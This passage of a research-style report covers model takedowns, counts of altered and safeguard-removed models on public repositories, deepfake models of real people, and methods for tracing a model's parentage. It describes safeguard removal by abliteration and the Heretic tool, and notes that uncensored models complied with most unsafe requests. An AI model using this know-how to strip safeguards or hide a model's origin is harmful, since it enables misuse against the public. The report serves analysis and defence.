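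Even so, the takedown may have had some effect. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from giving everyone ready-made models. Taking down the most obvious models could put off people who don't know how to make their own. Stokel-Walker gives no download figures, so any estimate of the size of this effect is a guess.

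### Withdrawals that nobody reports

Failed withdrawals are almost certainly overrepresented among these cases, because reporters chose most of them and a deleted model that turns up again makes a better story than one that disappears. In a hypothetical example, developers and platforms withdraw 1,000 models, and copies of 100 resurface. If reporters cover 20 of those 100 and 2 of the other 900, then 91 percent of the stories describe a failed withdrawal, although only 10 percent of the withdrawals failed in this way.

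Repositories sometimes disappear without announcement. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 language model repositories and found that 95 of them, about 0.2 percent, were no longer accessible by the end of the work. Some owners may only have renamed their models, and the check did not look for copies elsewhere. Still, many of the 95 were probably models that few people used and nobody saved.

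Demand probably explains much of the difference. LLaMA was among the best models that people could run on their own machines in early 2023, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was very popular. Civitai's archivists were saving a collection they had used for years. An obscure model with a dozen downloads might well disappear permanently when its owner deletes it. But people will tend to save a model that is useful to criminals, so this offers little reassurance to a developer worried about misuse.

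An investigator can show that a withdrawal failed by finding one working link, but nobody can show that it succeeded completely, because that would require searching every private drive. There would therefore be no confirmed cases of complete withdrawal even if thousands had occurred.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs, avoids some of this bias because it started from repositories rather than news stories. It searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed versions, many of them under different accounts. These versions stay online when the original disappears.

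The number of compressed versions per original varied widely. One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 of the 3,471 originals, and other users turned these into about 1,800 of the 8,164 compressed versions, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about 1.9 each. Some probably had none, so taking one of those down could remove the only public copy.

One account in the study, Triangle104, had published 936 compressed versions. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs asserts that copies persist elsewhere but does not report how many of the 936 it could still find, or who removed the models from Hugging Face. A follow-up count of the surviving copies would be one of the better ways to measure what a large takedown achieves.

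### Reducing access and ending it

Withdrawing a model ends access only if nobody who wants it can still get it. Withdrawal reduces access if some people give up, take longer to get the model or settle for something worse. The cases above are strong evidence that publishers can rarely end access to a popular model. They provide very little evidence about whether withdrawal reduces access, because reporters counted surviving copies rather than users.

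Researchers lose access to a hosted model when its provider shuts it down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that by June 2026 the major providers had shut down every closed model used in 1,348 scientific papers. By contrast, a researcher who had used Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a laboratory computer could still have repeated an experiment with that copy after Runway deleted the online one.

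The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removing open weights from hosting sites makes downloadable copies harder for some people to find and is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". This is plausible, because each extra step deters some people. After the Civitai ban, someone who wanted a model of a particular actress had to learn that the archive existed, find its website and follow a link to a file with a meaningless name. The ban barely affected members of the Discord group.

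The 10a Labs study offers indirect evidence that removing a model from a convenient library could reduce its use, even if the file remained elsewhere. The study covered 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models without safeguards. The instructions for 43 percent of them mention Ollama, a program with its own online library from which users can install a model with one command, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, several months before the supply of such models jumped. Convenience therefore seems to matter more than the number of models. But the timing is only a correlation, and open-weight models were also improving in mid-2025.

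Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed versions of these models, so action against them would affect far more of the supply than action against three of the 1,055 producers. The effect might not last long, since compressing a model takes little skill and others could take over the work.

The closest thing to a measurement of how a shutdown affects use concerns images rather than models. MrDeepfakes, a website for making and sharing fake sexual images of real people, closed in 2025, about a week after it became clear that the US Congress would pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied subsequent activity on three other forums. They compared the sections for fake images with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of sections for other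 pornography used to estimate how activity would have developed without the law and the closure.

The results suggested that such measures may change where and when people make and share the images without making them less common, which should lower expectations of what a takedown on one site can do. They do not settle the question for models, because the law and the closure came too close together for the comparison to separate their effects. Models also differ from finished images, which people can simply open and view, whereas a person with an adapter still has to find a compatible model and get both running.

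## What public repositories show about altered models

Researchers have used public model repositories to study how people alter models, how many altered versions exist and which models they come from. Hugging Face alone had more than 2.6 million of these repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). Most of what researchers know about these models' origins depends on what the uploaders, or their software, recorded.

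### How researchers rebuild a family tree

Someone who uploads an altered model to Hugging Face can name its parent in a field called base_model. The site's tags then show the parent and often the type of alteration, such as fine-tuning or quantization. Researchers collect the tags through the site's API and link each parent to its derivatives. The links form family trees, except where a merged model has several parents and joins two trees.

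*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used this method on 1.86 million Hugging Face models. One of its trees starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Of these, 18 came directly from IBM's model (5 fine-tuned and 13 quantized). Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own.

Many uploaders leave the field for the parent model empty, so researchers look for the parent elsewhere. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) read the tags first. If they found no parent there, they checked the configuration file that comes with an adapter, and then the model card, where the uploader describes the model.

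*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) also used the main configuration file, which the software needs to load a model and which often records the model that training started from. The file for the chatbot rockchatbot, for example, contains "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", a Microsoft model.

File names can also give clues about how a model was altered. The name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit suggests that somebody trained a Qwen model on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 and then quantized the result to 4 bits. Ajibode and colleagues use names only as a last resort. They then classify the model by the last keyword in its name, so they would record this one as quantized but not as distilled.

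### What the declared family trees look like

Wei and colleagues collected 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026 and found a usable parent link for 750,495 of them, about 29 percent. After they removed faulty links, their network had 685,139 models, including 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merged ones. Some of the models without a link are originals, and many are probably tests or abandoned uploads, so they are not all undeclared derivatives.

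Most of the recorded derivatives had no recorded derivatives of their own. Only 29,286 models, under 5 percent of the network, had both a recorded parent and a recorded derivative. But Laufer and colleagues found some chains nearly 40 generations deep.

Models without safeguards are often more steps away from the developer's model than ordinary derivatives are. The 8,164 compressed versions that 10a Labs found are all at least two steps away, because someone removed the safeguards before the model was compressed. Different people usually took these two steps, since only 24 percent of those who removed safeguards also published compressed versions.

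About 44 percent of the models in Wei and colleagues' network belong to one connected group. The group includes derivatives of BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, three models that Google, OpenAI and Alibaba trained separately. A single merge can connect two families, so two models in the same group don't necessarily share any weights.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the text of models' metadata. Models from the same family had more similar metadata than models picked at random, but two fine-tuned versions of one parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Metadata can therefore help identify a model's family, but it is a poor way to tell which model came from which. Some of the resemblance may come from software that fills in the models' descriptions, known as model cards. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated",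 and a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's.

### Which derivatives people download

A family tree gives equal weight to a model that nobody uses and one that thousands of people use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, therefore measured downloads. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they had its internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

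Hugging Face's metadata often didn't show how a model was made, so Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to read the model cards, papers and code for 2,875 models. These were the models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, and they accounted for about half of all downloads. In this sample, 21 percent of downloads went to fine-tuned models, 16 percent to models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general data) and 4 percent to quantized models. Seven percent went to models at least two alterations away from an original.

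The 7 percent figure is rough. The same breakdown lists three kinds of second alteration with shares of 7, 5 and 4 percent. These add up to 16, so either the categories overlap or they are not shares of all downloads. The figure may also be too low for Hugging Face as a whole, because a derivative of a derivative is less likely to reach the weekly top 200.

Quantized models made up 4 percent of downloads over the whole period, but their share rose from about 1 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2025. Three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats received over 22 percent of recent downloads.

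Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. Longpre and colleagues list the most downloaded models among those created between August 2024 and August 2025. A repository called stable-diffusion-v1-5 came second, with 2.4 percent of downloads, and one called stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive came fifth, with 1.1 percent. Both are almost certainly re-uploads, because the model itself dates from 2022. Demand for the model clearly continued after the deletion, though some of these downloads probably came from programs that fetch it automatically.

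Automatic downloads can make a model look more widely used than it is. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers' automated tests run, although hardly anyone uses that model. To limit such effects, Longpre and colleagues based many of their results only on downloads within a year of a model's creation. They still regard downloads as at best a proxy for use.

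### Missing and unreliable declarations

Ajibode and colleagues measured how much information uploaders leave out. They started with a list of Hugging Face models from January 2025 and kept 317,133 language models that had a task label and a readable configuration file. They could find the method of alteration for 47 percent of these and a licence for 41 percent.

Their starting list may be incomplete. It had 1,048,575 entries, exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel worksheet. Hugging Face had over 1.2 million models at about the same time, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). If a spreadsheet cut off the list, the percentages could still be about right, but some parent models would be missing.

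Some text naming a starting model, or parent, was available for 93 percent of the language models, but often it was only the location of a folder on the uploader's computer, such as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x", from which nobody else could identify the parent. When Ajibode and colleagues kept only parents that they could find in their own collection, 150,951 parent–child pairs remained. Even if every pair involved a different derivative, the pairs would cover fewer than half of the models.

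They then trained a program to predict missing details from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Its predictions of missing alteration methods raised the number of chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. The program predicts how somebody altered a model and what licence applies, but it doesn't identify an unknown parent, so it can't help with a derivative whose maker never said where it came from.

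None of these studies measured how often uploaders name the wrong parent. Where a model's card and configuration file both listed a parent, Ajibode and colleagues found that the two entries always matched. But this is weak evidence that the entries are accurate, because the same software may have written both, and anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can edit them.

Licences give some idea of how careful uploaders are. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child links, often to a more permissive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same terms, yet when the declared licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lack those terms. An uploader who gets the licence wrong may still name the right parent, but uploaders' declarations clearly receive little checking.

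### Deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to count the models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 such models and 14,908,183 downloads of them between November 2022 and December 2024. They looked through the models and judged that almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. The count predates Civitai's ban on such models in May 2025.

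The tag is only a rough guide to who the models depict, since at least one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. It also does not show whether the people depicted consented or what users made with the models. About 15 percent of the models also had the tag "sexy", but only 46 models had the tag "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid an explicit label.

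To check the pattern without relying on tags, Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 models by hand from their names and descriptions. All were fairly popular versions of Stable Diffusion or Flux, another family of image models, hosted on Civitai or Hugging Face. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96 percent of those people were women. These models made up 18 percent of the Civitai sample and 4 percent of the Hugging Face sample. The 2,080 can't be added to the 34,439 because many models are probably in both counts.

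The models were downloaded an average of 433 times each, but the 100 most popular, 0.3 percent of all the models, received about 10 percent of the downloads. The same person may have downloaded many models, and one download could lead to thousands of images or none. The total number of downloads is therefore good evidence of widespread interest, but it can't be used to determine how many people made deepfakes or how many images they made.

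### Models without safeguards

The simplest way researchers have counted models without safeguards is by their labels on Hugging Face. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count leaves out models whose makers removed the safeguards by another method or didn't mention doing so.

10a Labs searched more widely, using 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and going through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, which it classified with the language model GPT-5. GPT-5 rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate among those it kept is unknown.

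*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a way to find models that lack safeguards but whose names don't indicate it. The method starts from a small set of known examples and uses metadata to link models to each other and to their training data. A neural network then estimates which other models are likely to lack safeguards. One example is Nous-Capybara-7B, whose makers took a model without safeguards and fine-tuned it on data from which refusals had been deliberately removed. The search found about 11,000 models, according to 10a Labs. The method depends on uploaders declaring their parent models and data.

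Two other figures are useful mainly for comparison. One comes from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a September 2025 paper that examined repositories collected from Hugging Face. The other, reported by the law firm Akerman, comes from the creator of the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, who has an obvious interest in showing that people use it.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | About 11,000 | Models that a neural network judged likely to lack safeguards |
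| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | Repositories of models with altered safeguards |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Repositories from January 2024 to March 2026: 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed versions, 547 merges and 178 datasets |
| WYSU | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated in May 2026 |
| Akerman | Over 3,500 | Models made with Heretic, according to its creator, with 13 million downloads |

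The counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Comparing them can't show a trend either, because each uses a different definition. The growth within 10a Labs' data is more informative. People published about 89 new originals a month before Heretic appeared in late 2025, and an average of about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic had reduced the work to a single command, and in early 2026 it accounted for 54 percent of new originals.

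A model labeled "uncensored" may not answer every request. 10a Labs notes that when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested some of these models, they complied with 74 percent of unsafe requests. Publishing or downloading such a model also does not prove criminal intent. 10a Labs classified 25 percent of the 1,643 applications it found on GitHub as explicitly malicious and the other 75 percent as ambiguous.

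### What the records leave out

These studies don't include altered models that were never uploaded to a public repository, such as those kept on one person's computer, fine-tuned by a company for internal use, or shared in a private chat. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many such models exist. Most of the studies also cover only Hugging Face, and 10a Labs notes that its count leaves out ModelScope and Gitee, two Chinese sites.

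Deleted models disappear from later counts. Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data, so their data omit past downloads of models that had been withdrawn. If 10a Labs repeated its search today, it would no longer find the 936 compressed versions from Triangle104, the account that has since disappeared. Those made up 11 percent of the compressed versions it originally found.

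Download counts are an especially bad measure of use when people reach a model through a commercial host, which may download the files once and then serve the model to a million customers. Longpre and colleagues considered using data from OpenRouter, the marketplace that lists such hosts, but decided that its models and customers were too unrepresentative.

Researchers also exclude models on purpose, depending on what they want to measure. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of about 1,500 open models, counts a derivative only if it names one of those models as its parent and has more than five downloads. It leaves out copies converted for use on personal computers, a rule that would exclude many of the compressed models in 10a Labs' count. *Learning From the Best* kept only 66,909 of the 2.6 million repositories for its study of popularity. One of its filters removed everything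 smaller than 300 MiB, which excludes many adapters.

### Comparing two million models

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on declarations can compare the models themselves, by their weights or behaviour. The difficulty is the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among *n* models takes:

*n(n − 1) / 2*

Comparing every pair among 2 million models takes about 2 trillion comparisons, but comparing each model with 1,000 known base models takes only 2 billion. At a hundredth of a second each, a single machine would need about 630 years to compare all the pairs and about 230 days to compare the models with the known bases. With 2.6 million models, the totals rise to 3.4 trillion and 2.6 billion comparisons.

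Laufer and colleagues compared only short pieces of text, but they still had too many pairs to compare them all. Their 1.86 million models formed 3.47 trillion pairs, counting each pair in both directions, so they estimated average similarity from samples. Sampling can't identify the parent of a particular model.

A list of 1,000 base models would probably cover much of what people use, because most derivatives come from a small number of models, but it would leave out most of the 61,386 base models in Wei and colleagues' network. Comparing 2 million models with all 61,386 would take about 123 billion comparisons.

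Matching a model to its base identifies only its family. To find the direct parent, a researcher would have to compare models within the family. If the 2 million models fell into 1,000 equal families, this would add 2 billion comparisons. Real families vary widely in size, and one with 300,000 members would require 45 billion comparisons.

Checking new uploads is much easier. At a hundredth of a second per comparison, a repository could compare each one with 1,000 base models in ten seconds. This could reveal a missing or false declaration of the base model before the upload went public, as long as the comparison still worked after the alteration and the true base model was on the list.

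## Experiments on recognising an altered model

A repository that checks uploads against known base models needs a comparison that still works after someone has altered the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, count at least ten papers since 2024 that describe such a comparison. Given a known model and a suspect, the task is always to decide whether one derives from the other. Researchers usually compute a similarity score and treat any pair above a threshold as related. They miss derivatives if the threshold is too high, and wrongly accuse developers who trained their own models if it is too low.

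A similarity score between two models means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the number for days, until they saw it beside the scores of unrelated pairs, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

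The methods an investigator can use depend on their access to the suspect model. If the model is on Hugging Face, anyone can download it and compare its weights with those of the known model, or run it and record the values inside the network. If it runs behind a website, an investigator can only send questions and study the answers. Police investigating a criminal chatbot would often be limited to this, as would a developer who suspects a commercial service of breaking the licence on the developer's model.

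### Comparing weights

The simplest comparison lists the weights of one model in a fixed order as a vector *a*, lists the other model's weights in the same order as *b*, and computes their cosine similarity:

*cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)*

The top of the fraction multiplies each pair of corresponding weights and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors keeps the result between −1 and 1. For two unrelated vectors, positive and negative products mostly cancel, so with a million random weights in each, the result is typically within a few thousandths of zero.

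Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, had a similarity score of 0.9998 with its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's software correctly identified the parent but, because the score was so high, misclassified Nous-Hermes as a quantized copy.

The comparison also needs little data or computing power. The software, modelDNA, reads a sample of 100 to 300 MB from a model whose full download is about 15 GB. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and needs no specialised processor. The software reads the same positions in every model of the same shape, so the samples can be compared directly. A 4-bit version of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

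modelDNA combines cosine similarity with three other measures of the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 Hugging Face models whose publishers had documented the parentage, using eight candidate parents. It ranked the right parent first for all 13 models they scored, which included fine-tuned models and models with long further training. None of the 107 wrong pairings reached the reporting threshold of 0.90, and the highest got 0.66. They left two models out of the scoring because they expected modelDNA to perform poorly on them. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had enlarged a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and gave no firm verdict on a 4-bit copy in GPTQ format.

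Cosine similarity needs weights that correspond one to one, so it is less reliable when a model has been pruned, meaning that parts of it have been removed. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared Llama-2-7b with pruned versions of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and found almost no cosine similarity. On a broader set of models, however, the measure correctly identified 91.7 percent of 84 related pairs at a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly flagged none of 588 unrelated ones.

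### Comparing what happens inside the network

An investigator can also give both models the same inputs and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Suppose *n* inputs produce a table *X* in one model and *Y* in the other, with one row per input. Cosine similarity cannot compare the tables directly because their columns do not correspond and may differ in number.

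Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets round this by comparing relationships between inputs. It first computes *K = XXᵀ*, in which each entry measures how similarly the first model represents two of the inputs, and *L = YYᵀ* for the second model. Then:

*HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²*

*CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))*

Here *H* is a matrix that subtracts the averages, and *tr* adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The result is the cosine similarity of the two centred tables of relationships. The score rises when each model represents "Paris" and "Lyon" similarly and "carburettor" differently from both, regardless of which columns each model uses.

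CKA can give unrelated data a high similarity score. Tang and colleagues computed it for two sets of random numbers, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 columns, and got 0.976. With so many more columns than inputs, each input's similarity to itself dominates both of the similarity tables that CKA compares. A corrected formula gave 0.001.

The correction did not solve the problem for real models. Seven models, none derived from another, still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 when compared with one another. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Much of the resemblance therefore comes from training, apparently because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways. REEF, a well-known method based on uncorrected CKA, treats scores of 0.5 or more as a sign of derivation, and it wrongly flagged all 672 unrelated pairs in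 the main test. Raising the threshold would help, but the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap. Even with the correction, Qwen3-1.7b-Base scored higher against the separately trained Qwen2.5-7b-Base (0.685) than against its own chat version (0.674).

Tang and colleagues propose measuring how much each layer changes the activations instead. If *h⁽ˡ⁾* is the vector of activations entering layer *l*, the relative change is:

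*ρ⁽ˡ⁾ = ‖h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽ˡ⁾‖ / ‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖*

The designers combine this with the difference in *ρ* between neighbouring layers and the total distance the activations have moved. In a test on 56 models, a threshold of 0.5 separated all 98 related pairs from all 672 unrelated ones. Scores stayed close to 1 for six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b and remained high after pruning, quantization and merging. The designers ran the test themselves, on seven model families, and published it only in October 2026.

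### Refusal as a fingerprint

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use activations connected with refusing harmful requests. They run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations for each set at every layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

*r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖*

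The model's fingerprint is the average of these directions over its middle layers. Cosine similarity measures how close it is to other models' fingerprints. Computing a fingerprint requires the model's weights, even though the fingerprint concerns behaviour.

| Alteration | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adapters | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67 to 0.79 |
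| Training Llama 3.1 8B on DeepSeek R1's outputs | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| Safeguard removal | About 0.5 |
| Pruning | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| None (independently trained models) | Below 0.1 |

The first four rows show similarity to the original model, while the rows for pruning and for R1's outputs show similarity to other derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B.

Xu and Sheng then picked the closest base model for each of 76 derivatives of six base models, and were right every time. With 76 independent attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. The derivatives were popular models altered in the four ways at the top of the table, so none was pruned.

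Picking the closest of six candidates is much easier than deciding whether a suspect model is related to any of them, because the right parent can rank first even when every candidate scores high. Xu and Sheng report that REEF also identified the right parent for every model in a comparison on 48 derivatives, although its threshold failed completely in Tang and colleagues' test.

The result for safeguard removal is the most relevant to tracing the "uncensored" models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face. Abliteration suppresses the behaviour that this fingerprint measures, so it is a little surprising that so much of the signal remains, but Xu and Sheng tested only two abliterated models. Comparing the weights directly should work better on them, because abliteration leaves most of each weight matrix nearly unchanged.

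### A permutation test of independent training

Most of these methods need a collection of unrelated models to show what an ordinary score looks like. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that generates the comparison from the known model itself. The test relies on the hidden units in a layer, the small components that each compute one number, having no natural order. Shuffling them, and moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

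The test has three steps:

1. Compute a similarity score between the weights of the known model and the suspect.
2. Shuffle the known model's hidden units at random and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and calculate

*p = (1 + number of permutations scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of permutations)*

Training starts from random weights, and the usual training methods treat all the hidden units in a layer alike. If the two models started from separate random weights, the score for the known model's original order is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy, its 500th unit still resembles the known model's 500th unit, so the original order scores far higher than the shuffled ones.

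With 99 permutations, *p* is 0.38 if 37 of them score at least as high as the original order, and 0.01 if none do. It cannot go below 0.01, however similar the models are. A value of 0.01 means that independently trained models would produce so high a ranking one time in a hundred. It does not mean that there is a 1 percent chance that the models are independent. (Zhu and colleagues' own version breaks ties at random.)

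They also devised a faster calculation that needs no shuffling. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how well the pairing preserves the original order. Combining the results from all the layers can give values of *p* below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The faster test also connected Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

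To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points during training, the tests that give exact *p*-values returned values between 0.06 and 0.93, so similar training did not register as common descent. Comparisons of behaviour are much less reliable for telling the two apart.

Another version of the test works on models with different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs were distributed almost exactly like true *p*-values, and its results for every related pair were close to zero. It could also show which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B.

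A very small *p*-value doesn't show which model came first. Two chat models that different companies made from Llama 2 are related in this sense, although neither derives from the other. An investigator has to use release dates or other evidence to work out the direction of any derivation.

### Comparing answers to chosen questions

An investigator who can see only a model's answers has to find questions to which the known model and its derivatives give unusual answers. This worked in 2024, when the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders used queries to show that it was an unattributed derivative of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*).

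Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions, which make answers easy to compare however a model words them. Much as a teacher spots copying from shared mistakes, they look for questions that the known model gets wrong. From 3,000 questions they select 40 on which it chooses the same wrong answer confidently, even when the options appear in a different order, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same choice. The score is the share of answers that match:

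*A = (number of suspect's answers that match the known model's) / (number of questions asked)*

They ask each question with the options in four different orders, which makes 160 queries.

One demonstration used Qwen-2.5-7B as the known model. On 40 randomly chosen questions, its chat version gave the same answer as the known model 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model, did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the chat version matched the known model 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times, the number expected from guessing among four options.

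Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 770 pairs formed from 56 models; 98 of the pairs were related. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8 percent of the related ones. The derivatives included fine-tuned, quantized, merged and distilled models, and models with adapters. The method also worked when models were deployed differently, such as with a new system prompt or an assigned role. On 1,260 pairs covering 91 such deployments, it identified 93.5 percent of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate.

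Researchers often summarise such results with the AUC, the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Zhang and colleagues' method reached 0.967 on the first set of pairs, while four earlier query methods scored between 0.516 and 0.665. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text with no chat formatting, one of the earlier methods reached 0.988 and theirs 0.965, but theirs still caught more derivatives at the 1 percent false-alarm rate. They did not test their method against suspect models whose operators were trying to avoid recognition.

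Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compare the words a model considers rather than the one it chooses. They give each model 250 unfinished sentences and record the 20 tokens it rates as most likely to come next near its final layer. For each sentence, they compare the two models' sets of tokens, *F* and *G*, by Jaccard similarity:

*J = |F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|*

They then average over the sentences. Two sets of 20 tokens that share 18 contain 22 distinct tokens in total, so *J* is 18/22, or 0.82. The full method needs access to the model's internal values, but a usable version works with a service that reveals its five most likely tokens.

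Wu and colleagues compared 32 models. Pairs with no documented relationship had an average similarity score of 0.22. A model quantized to 8 bits scored 0.92 against its original, and models quantized to 4 bits scored 0.82 to 0.85. The closest pair of different models, Qwen2.5-32B and its own chat version, scored 0.81. This makes it hard to tell a 4-bit copy from a fine-tuned relative, but both score far higher than unrelated models.

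Identifying the exact base model was harder. DeepSeek made its distilled R1 models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, so each has a known base. Wu and colleagues tried to find the base of five of them among 33 candidates. The right base ranked first once and second four times, behind a close relative such as the chat version of the same base.

Models trained on the same data can also score as if they shared weights. Pairs of Pythia models that were trained on identical data but had no weights in common had an average score of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 average for fine-tuned models and their documented bases. Each average came from only three pairs, but models that other organisations had trained on the same data also scored well above unrelated ones. A high score from this method is therefore a reason to examine the weights, if they are available, but does not prove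 that one model was derived from another.

### Models with several parents

A merged model can match more than one parent, and a user may want to know how much came from each. Bin Adil and Aamir recover the proportions from the weights. If *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights and *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are samples from the candidate parents, then:

*y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1*

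If a weight is 0.510 in one parent, 0.496 in the other and 0.5044 in the merged model, the proportions that fit are 60 percent of the first parent and 40 percent of the second. Real merges are not this exact, so modelDNA finds the proportions that best fit about 500,000 weights. The parents are usually fine-tuned versions of the same base and therefore almost identical, which would make the answer unstable. Requiring the proportions to add up to 1 lets the software work with the differences between the parents, which are much more distinctive.

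Monarch-7B is a merge of three models, and its maker had published the proportions as 36, 34 and 30 percent. From the weights alone, modelDNA estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. For another merge, whose proportions varied from layer to layer, its estimates for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published proportions.

These estimates depend on having the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned version of Monarch-7B, and modelDNA assigned Monarch-7B 100 percent when it was on the candidate list. When it was missing, the software assigned 44 percent to one of the grandparents, which reflects real ancestry but doesn't show how AlphaMonarch-7B was made. The software also labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous", although it estimated the proportions nearly correctly. Monarch-7B did not meet its standard of evidence for a merge, and a lower standard would cause it to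 label some ordinary fine-tuned models as merges.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of possible ancestors instead of one. They measure the distance between the suspect's responses and those of every candidate, then use a permutation test to check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they move it into the set and test the remaining candidates. They stop when no candidate stands out. If *M\** contains all the true ancestors among the candidates and *M̂* is the set the procedure returns, the guarantee is:

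*Pr(M\* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α*

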